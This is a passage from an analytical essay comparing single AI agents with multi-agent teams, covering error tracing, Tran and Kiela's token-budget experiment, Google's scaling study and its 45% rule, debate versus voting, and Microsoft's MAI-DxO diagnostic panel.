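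Running the question again would have been a poor substitute, because agents can take different steps on two runs with identical instructions. A repeat may succeed where the original failed, or fail for another reason. If the hospital didn't record how its agents produced the original letter, it can't count on finding out by having them write it again.

Anthropic's engineers also monitor how the agents make decisions and interact, but to protect users' privacy they don't monitor the contents of individual conversations. They can still discover, for example, that many runs stop after one failed search. A hospital investigating one patient's bleed also needs the contents, including the 62 that one agent passed to the next, and will have to protect them as it protects the rest of her file.

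People found some problems only by trying the system. Testers noticed that early agents tended to choose websites written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers. A trace would record each choice, but someone would still have to recognize that the sources were bad.

The citation agent makes the report traceable in a different way, by linking its claims to sources. For the discharge letter, this might have been the most useful agent. A citation beside the 62 would have led the doctor to the laboratory report, which had its date at the top. But she had nineteen other letters waiting and might not have had time to open it.

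A citation doesn't show which agent made a mistake. Suppose a law firm's team of agents reports an out-of-date filing deadline and correctly cites the out-of-date web page it came from. A lawyer who follows the link can discover the error, but she can't tell whether the subagents found only the old page or one of them found the current rule and the lead agent left it out. The citation agent also works from the finished report, so it has nothing to attach a citation to when the team misses something altogether. To trace a mistake to an agent, the firm would need the subagents' original findings as well as the report.

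Anthropic's engineers recommend a practice that could help with this, although for other reasons. For some kinds of output, a subagent can save its full work to a file and send the lead agent only a reference. This saves tokens and avoids what they call a "game of telephone", the same problem that led MetaGPT's designers to use documents. If the organisation keeps the files, it also has a record of what each subagent found before it was summarised.

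### One agent with the same budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) argues, with a mathematical argument and an experiment, that many reported advantages of teams come from computation that was not counted.

Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. The agents produce M from C, so M can't contain any information about Y that wasn't already in C. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory:

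I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) is how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. In the discharge example, the patient's file contains both kidney results and their dates, but the message to the dosing agent contains only the number 62. However capable the dosing agent is, it can't work out from that message that yesterday's result was 28.

To get from information to errors, imagine two doctors, one with the whole file and one with only a summary of it. The doctor with the file could write the same summary, put the file away and follow her colleague's reasoning from there. She would then be right exactly as often as he is. Since she may also find a better way to use the file, her lowest possible error rate can't be higher than his:

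lowest error rate from C ≤ lowest error rate from M

The proof is sound, but it assumes the best possible use of both C and M, which real models don't achieve. For example, a worked solution to an arithmetic problem contains no information about the answer that wasn't already in the problem, but most people would find the solution more useful. Tran and Kiela account for imperfect use by replacing C with a degraded version that represents what the agent can effectively use. The inequality then no longer determines which side does better, because a good message drawn from the full context may be more useful than a poor reading of that context.

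The argument also assumes that the team's messages come from material the single agent already has. Anthropic's subagents fetch documents, and if they read pages that a single agent never opened, their messages can contain facts missing from its context. The inequality then doesn't rule out a better answer from the team. Tran and Kiela limit their study to text-only reasoning and exclude tools. Their argument therefore applies more directly to writing a discharge letter, when all the evidence is in one file that fits in the context, than to research on the open web.

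The experiment used multi-hop questions, which require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of the director of a prize-winning film. It controlled the number of thinking tokens, meaning the text a model generates while working towards an answer, excluding the prompt and the final answer. A single agent could use the whole allowance, while a team had to divide it among its members. The teams were of five kinds: agents taking successive steps, agents solving separate subtasks in parallel, agents with different roles working on the same question, two agents debating, and independent agents whose answers go to a judge.

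These are the average shares of correct answers for the single agent and three of the teams, across four models and two sets of questions:

| Maximum thinking tokens | Single agent | Successive steps | Different roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

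Tran and Kiela set aside the results at 100 tokens because neither a team nor a single agent could reason usefully with so few. The single agent led the teams by at least three points at 1,000 tokens. At 10,000, it led the debaters and the agents with different roles by less than one point, and only the team working in successive steps was still clearly behind.

Debate sometimes did better than the single agent. With 5,000 tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the main comparison, debate got 47.0% of the harder questions right and the single agent got 41.9%. This may be partly because the single agent stopped thinking too soon. It reached 45.5% when the researchers told it to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering.

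"Equal thinking tokens" here means an equal maximum. With a limit of 1,000, the single agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash used about half as many thinking tokens as the team working in successive steps, although Tran and Kiela caution that their count for the Gemini models is approximate. The single agent still did better. It alone was right on 124 questions, and the team alone was right on 72. On 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply. An investigator with the trace could look for the point where the team dropped the answer, but someone who saw only the reply wouldn't know it had appeared.

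### When a team can still win

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction about imperfect use of context by damaging the text they gave to one of the smaller models. When they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the team working in sequence did better than the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent's lead narrowed but never disappeared. The test with irrelevant sentences is more realistic for a hospital, whose files contain plenty of irrelevant material.

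Still, a few extra sentences are much less text than a file of several hundred thousand tokens. Willison, in *Subagents*, a guide to coding agents, writes that context windows usually max out at around 1,000,000 tokens and that benchmarks frequently show better results below 200,000. A team might have an advantage on files that fit in one context but are too long for a model to use well. This experiment can't settle that, and it provides little evidence about agents with tools, which Kim and colleagues included in their comparison of 260 configurations at Google.

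Anthropic's advice has become more cautious. *Building multi-agent systems* names three situations in which teams of agents consistently do better than a single agent: when irrelevant material crowds the context, when parts of the task can run in parallel, and when one agent would have too many tools or conflicting instructions. It says that in other situations the overhead of coordination usually outweighs the benefit. Some developers Anthropic worked with spent months building a team of agents, then found that better instructions for a single agent gave equivalent results.

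When a team makes sense, the guide recommends dividing the work by the information each agent needs. An agent that writes a piece of software should also write its tests, because it already has the reasons for its choices in context. MetaGPT does nearly the opposite. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

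The guide makes an exception for checkers, because a checker can often test a result without knowing how another agent produced it. But a checker with vague instructions may run one or two tests, see them pass and approve everything. By this standard, the hospital was right to have a separate checking agent, but its instruction to "find errors" was too vague. "Compare every test value with the latest laboratory result" would have been better, provided the agent could open those results.

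In October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) went further and advised many customers to merge their subagents back into one agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German summary of the advice, reports that many companies had built teams that mirrored their organisation charts, with separate subagents for invoices, shipping and returns. Each department tested its own subagent, and nobody measured the overall result. One unnamed customer found a single agent about twice as fast as its previous team, though a single company's measurement is weak evidence.

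Yet much larger teams have succeeded at work whose parts depend on each other. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, for about $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of agents produced a computer-checkable proof of the theorem in just under two weeks, using about six billion output tokens. The agents stored the statement of each intermediate result separately from its proof, so an agent could rely on a result without reading how another had proved it. The proof-checking software could reject a faulty step whichever agent wrote it, but no comparable check exists for a discharge letter or a legal memo.

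These projects show that large teams can do such work, but not whether a single agent could have done it for less. Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, compared parallel subagents with a single agent at equal time and equal cost on tasks such as building whole programs. On randomly chosen tasks, the subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent. The gain was larger on hard tasks, but with GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent achieved most of it when told in one sentence to start by probing a working example of the program. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, single agents checked their own work more and the team's advantage shrank.

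A single agent also gained some of the benefit of separate contexts by periodically restarting with an empty conversation. In long runs, it made faster early progress than an agent that kept its whole history. A hospital that wants several agents because one loses track of information in long files could try this first. It would still need to record the handoff between sessions, because each new session would have only what the previous one left for it.

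## Google's controlled comparison: when a team helps and how errors spread

Tran and Kiela compared single agents and teams that could only reason about text, but a bank's agents would also search, calculate and query databases. Researchers at Google and MIT tested agents with such tools and published their first results in 2025 as *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one benchmark and one of five designs. Depending on the task and the design, teams scored as much as 80.8% above a single agent's average or as much as 70% below it.

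The models came from OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude families. The six benchmarks covered financial analysis, web research, office tasks such as managing email and calendars, crafting objects in the game Minecraft, repairing software, and operating a computer through typed commands. Within a benchmark, every design had the same tools and prompts. Each design also had the same budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt on average.

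### One wrong number in five designs

Suppose a bank uses a team of agents to assess a loan to a small manufacturer, and one agent misreads the company's yearly revenue of £4.8 million as £48 million. The effect of that error depends on the team's design.

A single agent keeps the £48 million figure in its history. It may later detect that the figure doesn't fit the tax bill, but there is no other agent to check it.

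In the independent design, three agents work without contact and a final step joins their outputs. If one agent misreads the revenue as £48 million, that figure goes into the assessment even if the other two read it correctly, because nothing compares the three reports.

Under central coordination, an orchestrator directs three agents over up to five rounds and cross-checks their reasoning before combining it. It can spot the two different revenues and ask again. If it misses the error, it may put the £48 million into the next round's instructions, and every agent would then work from that figure.

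In the decentralised design, three agents read one another's work and debate it for three rounds. Two agents with the right figure can correct the third, or the third can persuade them that its wrong figure is right. The hybrid design combines an orchestrator with a limited number of direct messages between agents, which gives them more chances both to catch the error and to misunderstand each other.

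The researchers measured how often four kinds of mistake occurred:

| Kind of mistake | Single agent | Independent | Central | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Calculations drifting more than 5% from the right value | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out established information that a step needs | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
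| Misunderstandings between agents | none possible | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

Hybrid teams had misunderstandings in 12.4% of cases, and their calculations drifted more often than a single agent's, at 26.4%.

Central coordination helped most with omissions. The mistake in the discharge letter was an omission, because the records agent left out the date of the kidney test. But the hospital's team worked in a fixed sequence, which isn't one of the five designs, and had no orchestrator that saw both the patient's file and the draft.

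### Why finance divides well and crafting doesn't

The next table gives the single agent's average score on the four original benchmarks and how much each kind of team changed it. The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the share of correct answers rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Central | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
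| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.7% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.4% | −41.4% |

Hybrid teams gained 73.2% on finance. They lost 39.0% on crafting, which made them the least bad team there.

A question about a company's finances is easy to divide among agents. One can study revenue trends while another studies costs and a third compares the company with its market, all without waiting for each other. Their answers are also mostly structured numbers, which are easy to compare.

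Crafting takes a series of steps, each of which uses up materials. An agent that turns its logs into planks no longer has the logs, so an agent planning a later step has to know exactly what the earlier steps left. The researchers think that tracking this already takes most of the token budget, and that messages between agents then reduce what remains for reasoning. Hybrid teams averaged 44 turns per task, compared with 7 for a single agent.

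General difficulty doesn't explain why teams did better in finance than in crafting. The researchers scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and finance (0.407) and crafting (0.419) were almost equal. They suggest that teams stop helping above about 0.40, but finance, where teams gained most, scored just above that. The score also partly reflects how badly teams did on each benchmark, so a bank couldn't use it to predict whether a team will help with a new task.

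A bank would do better to ask whether one part of the job changes facts that another part relies on. It can probably divide a credit review by topic, but restructuring a company's debts is more like crafting, because every repayment to one creditor changes what is left for the next.

The loss on crafting is firmer evidence than the gain on finance. Across the four benchmarks, central teams and single agents succeeded about equally often (46.3% and 46.6%), but the single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. The central teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, presumably because the reasoning budget didn't cover everything they sent each other. *PACE* (2026), a study of how to separate coordination from extra computing, sets a sensible standard for such comparisons. A comparison meant to show that teams fail should give the single agent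 no more computing than the team, and one that credits a gain to teamwork should give it at least as much. The crafting result meets this standard, but the finance result may not.

### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues found that how well one agent did alone was the most reliable predictor of whether a team would help. Once a single agent scored above roughly 45%, adding more agents tended to bring no improvement or make results worse.

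The number comes from a regression, an equation fitted to all the results. In the first version, the part that directly involves the number of agents *n* was:

0.063 × log(1 + n) − 0.408 × P × log(1 + n)

P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Adding agents raises the predicted score only while 0.408 × P is less than 0.063, or P is below about 0.154. The researchers convert this threshold to a score of about 45%. But the average single-agent score in that version was 46.6%, so a threshold slightly above average should be slightly higher than 46.6%. The calculation also ignores other things that change when a team replaces one agent, such as overhead. For both reasons, 45% is a rough figure.

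They then tested the rule on the two benchmarks they had added, software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and typed commands (Terminal-Bench), and it predicted the effect of teams in 94% of cases. That figure seems to rest on a generous count, because the published scores give about 94% if a team counts as helpful whenever the best of the four team designs beats the single agent. For instance, GPT-5 nano scored 25% alone on typed commands and its four teams scored 20%, 20%, 25% and 30%, so by this count teams helped. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so the best team solved one more task than the single agent. If the average of the four teams has to beat the single agent instead, the rule is right for 15 of the 18 published pairs of model and benchmark, or 83%.

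The software repair results are still the best evidence for the rule, because the task stays the same and only the model changes. The three models that scored 40% or less alone did better in teams on average, while the six that scored 50% or more alone did worse. GPT-5 nano rose from 5% alone to 35% with central coordination, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% to 50%.

This partly answers the objection in *PACE* that low and high single-agent scores tend to come from different benchmarks. Among the original four benchmarks, crafting has both a high single-agent score and steps that depend on each other, so those results alone can't show which of the two hurt the teams.

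*PACE* also recommends comparing odds, because relative gains shrink as the starting score rises. On finance, central coordination roughly tripled the odds of a right answer, from 0.54 to 1.71. The same improvement in odds would raise an agent's score from 80% to about 93%. The relative gain is only 16%, but the change would remove nearly two thirds of the errors, which would probably matter a great deal to a bank.

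Luck can also make the rule look stronger than it is. If a single agent happens to do well on its 20 tasks, its score overstates its ability and the team's gain looks too small, which produces the predicted pattern by chance. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) separates this effect from a real dependence on ability, and cites several other studies in which teams helped less as models improved. Luck probably doesn't explain a rise from 5% to 35%, but it could easily explain many of the smaller differences.

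The regression supports the rule less well than the researchers suggest. The term that expresses saturation multiplies the single agent's score by the number of agents, and it doesn't pass a strict test that allows for similarities between results on the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The researchers call saturation their most robust finding because the term for the single agent's score alone passes that test (p = 0.004), but that term mainly shows how hard the task is.

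*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect something like the rule. In its model, a hierarchy of agents has a saturation point, and near that point extra agents or layers add very little.

### The penalty for many tools

The researchers also report that teams do worse on tasks with many tools. One possible reason is that each agent has only a share of the budget and uses some of it to read and write messages, which leaves less for the tools.

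The evidence on tool count is thin, because every task in a benchmark comes with the same tools, so six benchmarks provide at most six tool counts. The effect is statistically significant if every configuration counts as a separate observation (p = 0.002), but not after the researchers account for the grouping of configurations by benchmark (p = 0.205). Decentralised teams gained 5.7% on the office benchmark, which had the most tools (16).

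In the first version, the calculated penalty for a task with 16 tools is larger for a single agent (2.46) than for a hybrid team (0.39), yet the researchers concluded that tools hurt teams more. A bank whose agents use many tools should test for itself whether that conclusion holds.

### What "17.2 times" measures

The first version defines error amplification as a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's:

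A = E(team) / E(single agent)

If a single agent gets 10 of 100 loan files wrong and a team gets 15 wrong, A is 1.5. If the team gets only 5 wrong, A is 0.5, which means the team has reduced errors.

The researchers report an amplification of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centrally coordinated teams. These figures can't be ratios of task failure rates. Single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks on the original four benchmarks, so a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only about 1.9. Independent agents failed 63.0%, which gives a ratio of 1.18.

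Simple probability sets a similar limit. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers several agents that work on separate parts of a task, each with the same chance of error, where one undetected error spoils the result. With three agents and a 10% chance of error each, the result is wrong with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, so A is 2.71. It can never exceed the number of agents. If an orchestrator caught half of the errors, the failure rate would fall to 14.3% and A to 1.43. (One agent that did all three parts itself, with the same 10% chance of error on each, would also fail 27.1% of the time, so dividing the work isn't what causes the extra failures.)

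The current version describes 17.2 and 4.4 as trace-level figures, which come from analysing the text of the stored runs, and distinguishes them from a task-level measure. In Google's announcement of the first version, Kim and colleagues described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, but such a rate can't exceed 100%. The trace-level figures seem to reflect how far mistakes spread through the record, not how often a customer gets a wrong answer.

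The study's results allow three comparisons with a single agent:

| Ratio to a single agent | Independent | Central |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Factual errors | 1.05 | 0.77 (average of the three designs whose agents communicate) |
| Trace-level amplification | 17.2 | 4.4 |

In the same study, teams that communicated made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, so a risk manager who saw only the last row could wrongly conclude that central coordination makes errors more than four times as common. In all three rows, independent agents do worse than agents whose work is checked, and the figures probably can't support a stronger conclusion.

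Experiments that introduce errors on purpose show more clearly how a team's design affects them. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) injected faults into the messages between agents on 100 tasks, using three team layouts and three model set-ups. Switching to a "flat" layout, the most effective change, rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching the model rescued at most 4.5%. If a bank's agents keep passing on damaged messages, a newer model may not help much.

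### What the fitted equation can predict

The researchers wanted an equation that developers could use to choose a design. The first version, fitted to 180 configurations on four benchmarks, explained 51.3% of the variation in scores not used to fit it. When they added 80 configurations from the two coding benchmarks, the figure fell to 37.3% (a cross-validated R² of 0.373), or 41.3% with a different measure of the models' ability. The equation therefore leaves well over half of the variation unexplained.

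The evidence on error amplification also weakened. The first version reported that errors spread more severely on tasks with many tools (p = 0.007), but this effect was no longer significant with the new data (p = 0.332). Error amplification on its own isn't significant either (p = 0.658). One related effect remained significant, which is that designs with high amplification did worse where single agents did well (p = 0.030). However, the researchers used one fixed amplification value for each design on every benchmark, so it is hard to tell from the regression whether those designs did worse because errors spread or because of another feature, such as the time their agents spent talking.

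The equation is better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. It identified the best of the five designs in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. The announcement from Kim and colleagues called these cases "unseen tasks", but they were new configurations on benchmarks already used to fit the equation, not tasks that were new in the ordinary sense, such as work on a bank's credit files.

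The predictor did poorly with new models, even on a familiar benchmark. When the researchers tested it on web research with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, but a centralised or decentralised team was best each time. The 45% rule did better. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and gained only 6.7% from its best team, while the two Gemini models scored 36% and 34% alone and gained around 40%.

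Kim and colleagues now claim less for their work. In the first version, they called their equation "the first universal equation for agentic systems". In the journal version, they describe the 45% threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems about right.

### What a bank could conclude

A bank should run a single agent on past cases with known answers before it builds a team. If the agent does badly and the work splits into separate parts, a team is worth trying. The bank should then give the single agent as much total computing as the team uses, including for messages between agents. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a better result came from the team or from the extra computing.

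A single agent good enough for high-stakes work probably already scores above 45%, where adding agents tends not to raise the average score. No bank, for example, should let agents decide loans if they are right less than half the time. Averaged across the models, even the best team design on the finance benchmark got 37% of the questions wrong. A bank may still want a second agent as a checker, because preventing one very expensive mistake can be worthwhile even if the average score barely moves. The study doesn't show whether a checker would help in this way, because it measured how often teams succeeded and didn't weigh mistakes by their cost.

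If the bank chooses a central team and wants to use cheaper models for some of the agents, it may do better to keep the best model for the workers than for the orchestrator. That arrangement scored higher in the web research tests in all three model families. With Claude models, strong workers under a weaker orchestrator scored 42%, compared with 37% for weaker workers under a strong orchestrator. Using the strong Claude model throughout scored 43%.

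The bank should also compare the outputs of independent agents before joining them. In the loan example, an ordinary program without a language model would have found the discrepancy by comparing the revenue in the three reports.

The bank can't tell from final scores how an error passed between agents. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) recommends examining each agent's inputs and outputs as well as the final result, because an error can change a message without changing the outcome. The misread figure of £48 million might do no harm in one application, where the company would have qualified for the loan anyway, and cause a bad loan in the next. A bank that stored the messages could find the misreading in the first application, before it led to a bad loan.

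## Microsoft's diagnostic panel: agents that argue about a patient

In Google's comparison, debate between agents helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Microsoft built a medical system, MAI-DxO, on the idea that arguing helps. It simulates a panel of five doctors, one of whom is assigned to disagree with the others. In October 2026, *Science* published a study in which the panel solved difficult cases more than twice as often as human doctors. Most of that lead comes from the underlying model, though, and a single model appears to generate what all five simulated doctors say.

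### Debating and voting

Du and colleagues popularized debate between language models in 2023 with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes a new answer. After a few rounds, the copies usually agree. Du and colleagues found that debating copies did better than a single copy on arithmetic and school mathematics. On some questions, every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have produced.

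But a group of copies can also do better than a single copy just by voting. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li measured the effects of voting and debate separately on seven benchmarks, and majority voting alone accounted for most of the gain that earlier work had credited to debate.

It's easy to see why voting helps. Suppose three copies each have a 70% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three copies are right or if exactly two are:

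0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

So a vote raises the success rate from 70% to 78.4% before any copy has read another's answer. (Real copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.)

Choi and colleagues also prove that, in their mathematical model of debate, a further round doesn't change an agent's expected chance of being right. If p(t) is that chance after round t, then

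expected p(t+1), given everything up to round t = p(t)

A process with this property is called a martingale. In a simpler version of their model, every copy adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group, possibly its own, in each round. If two of the three copies are right, each copy has a two-thirds chance of holding the right answer after the round. Some groups improve and others get worse, but on average two thirds of the answers are still right. If the copies continue until they all agree, they settle on the right answer 70% of the time, so they lose the 8.4 points that a vote would have gained.

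The proof depends on the assumption that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one with the same number of supporters. That seems too pessimistic for arithmetic, where a copy that finds a mistake can point to it and the others can check. The assumption is more plausible for a forecast, or for a symptom that fits four diseases, where nobody can settle the argument right away.

Agents can also do worse than the proof predicts if they give in to the majority. Wynn and colleagues found in 2025 that pressure to agree led debating agents to drop correct minority views. This is a risk in medicine, where the agent that thinks of the rare disease will often be alone.

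### An experiment with forecasts

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared debate with four other designs on 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All the events were decided after the model's training data ended. Every design used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the same tools, which could look up a market's details and past prices but couldn't search the web.

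In the independent design, three agents made forecasts separately and a program combined the forecasts. In the debate, three agents read each other's forecasts and revised their own over two rounds. A "consensus" team continued for up to three rounds, stopping early if its forecasts came within five percentage points of each other. Of the other two designs, one ran three agents in a fixed sequence and the other used an orchestrator with three specialists.

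The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04.

| Design | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent agents | 0.159 | $0.10 |
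| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | 0.181 | $0.10 |
| Market price | 0.152 | – |

The debaters did worse than the independent agents and cost more than twice as much. The Brier score also splits into parts that show where they lost ground:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it was 0.249 for everyone. Calibration error measures whether events forecast at, say, 70% happen about 70% of the time, and it was 0.020 for both the debaters and the independent agents. Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and it was lower for the debaters, at 0.100 compared with 0.110 for the independent agents. Before the experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted that debate would reduce resolution, because pressure to agree removes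 useful disagreement.

The result is fragile. No difference between any two designs was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the researchers estimate that it would take roughly 2,000 questions to settle whether debate really did worse than independent forecasts. Most of the gap came from 16 questions about economics. The two designs tied on sports, and the debaters did better on cryptocurrency. The evidence that debate costs more is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces accuracy.

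### The patient behind the gatekeeper

Medical exam questions usually give all the relevant facts at once, but a doctor has to decide which facts to look for. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that includes this part of the job, using 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine.

The diagnostician, which can be a person or an AI system, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. At each turn it can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which normally ends the case. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. It doesn't interpret results, and it rejects vague requests, so the diagnostician has to order a specific blood test rather than "blood work".

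Sometimes the diagnostician orders a test that the real patient never had. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but this gave away that the diagnostician was on the wrong track. Now it makes up a result that fits the rest of the case, without saying so.

When the diagnostician commits to a diagnosis, another model compares it with the published one and grades it from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The benchmark also adds up the price of the tests and $300 for each visit. To check the grading, doctors regraded 56 of the AI system's diagnoses and 56 from human participants. They disagreed with the model five times, and in four of those cases they thought its grade was too strict.

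### Five doctors in one reply

Microsoft's panel, the diagnostician in this test, has five members:

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Ranks the three most likely diagnoses and updates the ranking after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best distinguish the leading diagnoses |
| Dr. Challenger | Looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could disprove it |
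| Dr. Stewardship | Proposes cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little |
| Dr. Checklist | Silently checks that test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent |

Microsoft's own descriptions differ on how many agents the panel contains. The company's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), describes orchestrating multiple language models, and the research paper describes a deliberation "between sets of agents with defined roles". But the paper also says that "a single language model role-plays five distinct medical personas". That could still mean five separate calls to the same model, each with its own instructions, so that each doctor's input and output could be stored separately, but the transcript at the end of the paper suggests that the panel doesn't work this way.

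The patient in the transcript is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. The panel asks fifteen questions in its first three turns, without a line from any of the doctors. In the fourth turn it lists three possible diagnoses. The first is IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, and the second is Erdheim-Chester disease, in which abnormal cells build up in the tissues. Dr. Test-Chooser, Dr. Challenger and Dr. Stewardship then speak for about a line each, and the panel orders three sets of blood tests. Dr. Challenger points out that bone involvement would favour Erdheim-Chester, but accepts that blood testing should come first because it is quicker and cheaper.

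The blood test for IgG4 comes back normal. The panel moves Erdheim-Chester disease to the top of the list and orders a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a genetic test. The results all support that diagnosis. The panel gives its diagnosis, receives a standard request to confirm it, and repeats the diagnosis, which is correct.

All the doctors' lines in a turn appear in one reply, directly above the orders, with no exchange between the doctors. Dr. Challenger's objection and its withdrawal are in the same sentence. By Kim and colleagues' definition, an agent has a single loop and a single history, so the standard panel is one agent with elaborate instructions. The version in *Science* seems to work the same way, since 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, also describes one underlying model playing all five doctors.

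One variant of the system adds a separate model call to estimate the cost of the proposed tests, and the panel can then cancel some of them. A second, which Microsoft calls an ensemble, runs several complete panels independently on the same case, and one more panel picks the best of their diagnoses. The ensemble is a team in the ordinary sense, although its panels don't debate with each other.

Using one model for all five roles avoids handoffs between the doctors. Dr. Stewardship works from the same conversation as Dr. Hypothesis, so no detail can go missing between them, as the date of the kidney test did in the discharge letter. But a misreading can affect the whole panel. If the model reads a normal result as abnormal, Dr. Challenger may well reason from the same mistake.

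### What the panel added in 2025

These are the main results from the first study. The models worked on all 304 cases, and the doctors on the 56 most recent ones.

| Diagnostician | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
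| Ensemble of panels using o3 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Replacing GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length, raised accuracy by 29 points. Adding the five doctors to o3 raised it by another 3.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The doctors helped weaker models much more, and the average gain across all the models Nori and colleagues tested was 11 points. Google's comparison similarly found that teams helped least when a single agent was already good at the task.

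Microsoft's announcement led with the ensemble's 85% score, which was 6.9 points higher than that of o3 alone. More than half of that gain, 3.6 points, came from running several panels instead of one. This looks a lot like the gain from voting, except that a final panel chooses the answer instead of a vote count. The study omits the obvious comparison, several separate runs of o3 without the doctors followed by the same final choice, so the doctors may have contributed little to the 85%.

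The panel had a much larger effect on cost, cutting the price of testing by about 40% with no budget and by about 70% with one. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel considered poisoning in the first round and asked about hand sanitiser, which the patient admitted drinking. The panel confirmed the diagnosis for a total of $795.

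It isn't clear that saving money required a panel of five doctors. The bare model had only a few lines of instructions, which were to "ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis" and didn't mention cost. The panel had instructions to save money, to order no more than three tests at a time, and to check whether a test was redundant. A bare model with a sentence or two about cost might have saved much of that money too. The same doubt applies to ChatDev's roles.

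Nori and colleagues credit Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger with making the panel look for evidence against the diagnosis it favoured, based on reading cases where the panel and the model working alone disagreed. They didn't run the panel without Dr. Challenger, which would have directly tested whether arguing helped.

### The results in *Science*

The October 2026 study used a newer model, GPT-5, and let some of the doctors consult textbooks and online references. On the 304 journal cases, the panel was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors with references and 22% for doctors without them. The study also added 325 emergency department cases, which were more typical than the journal cases. On those, the panel scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

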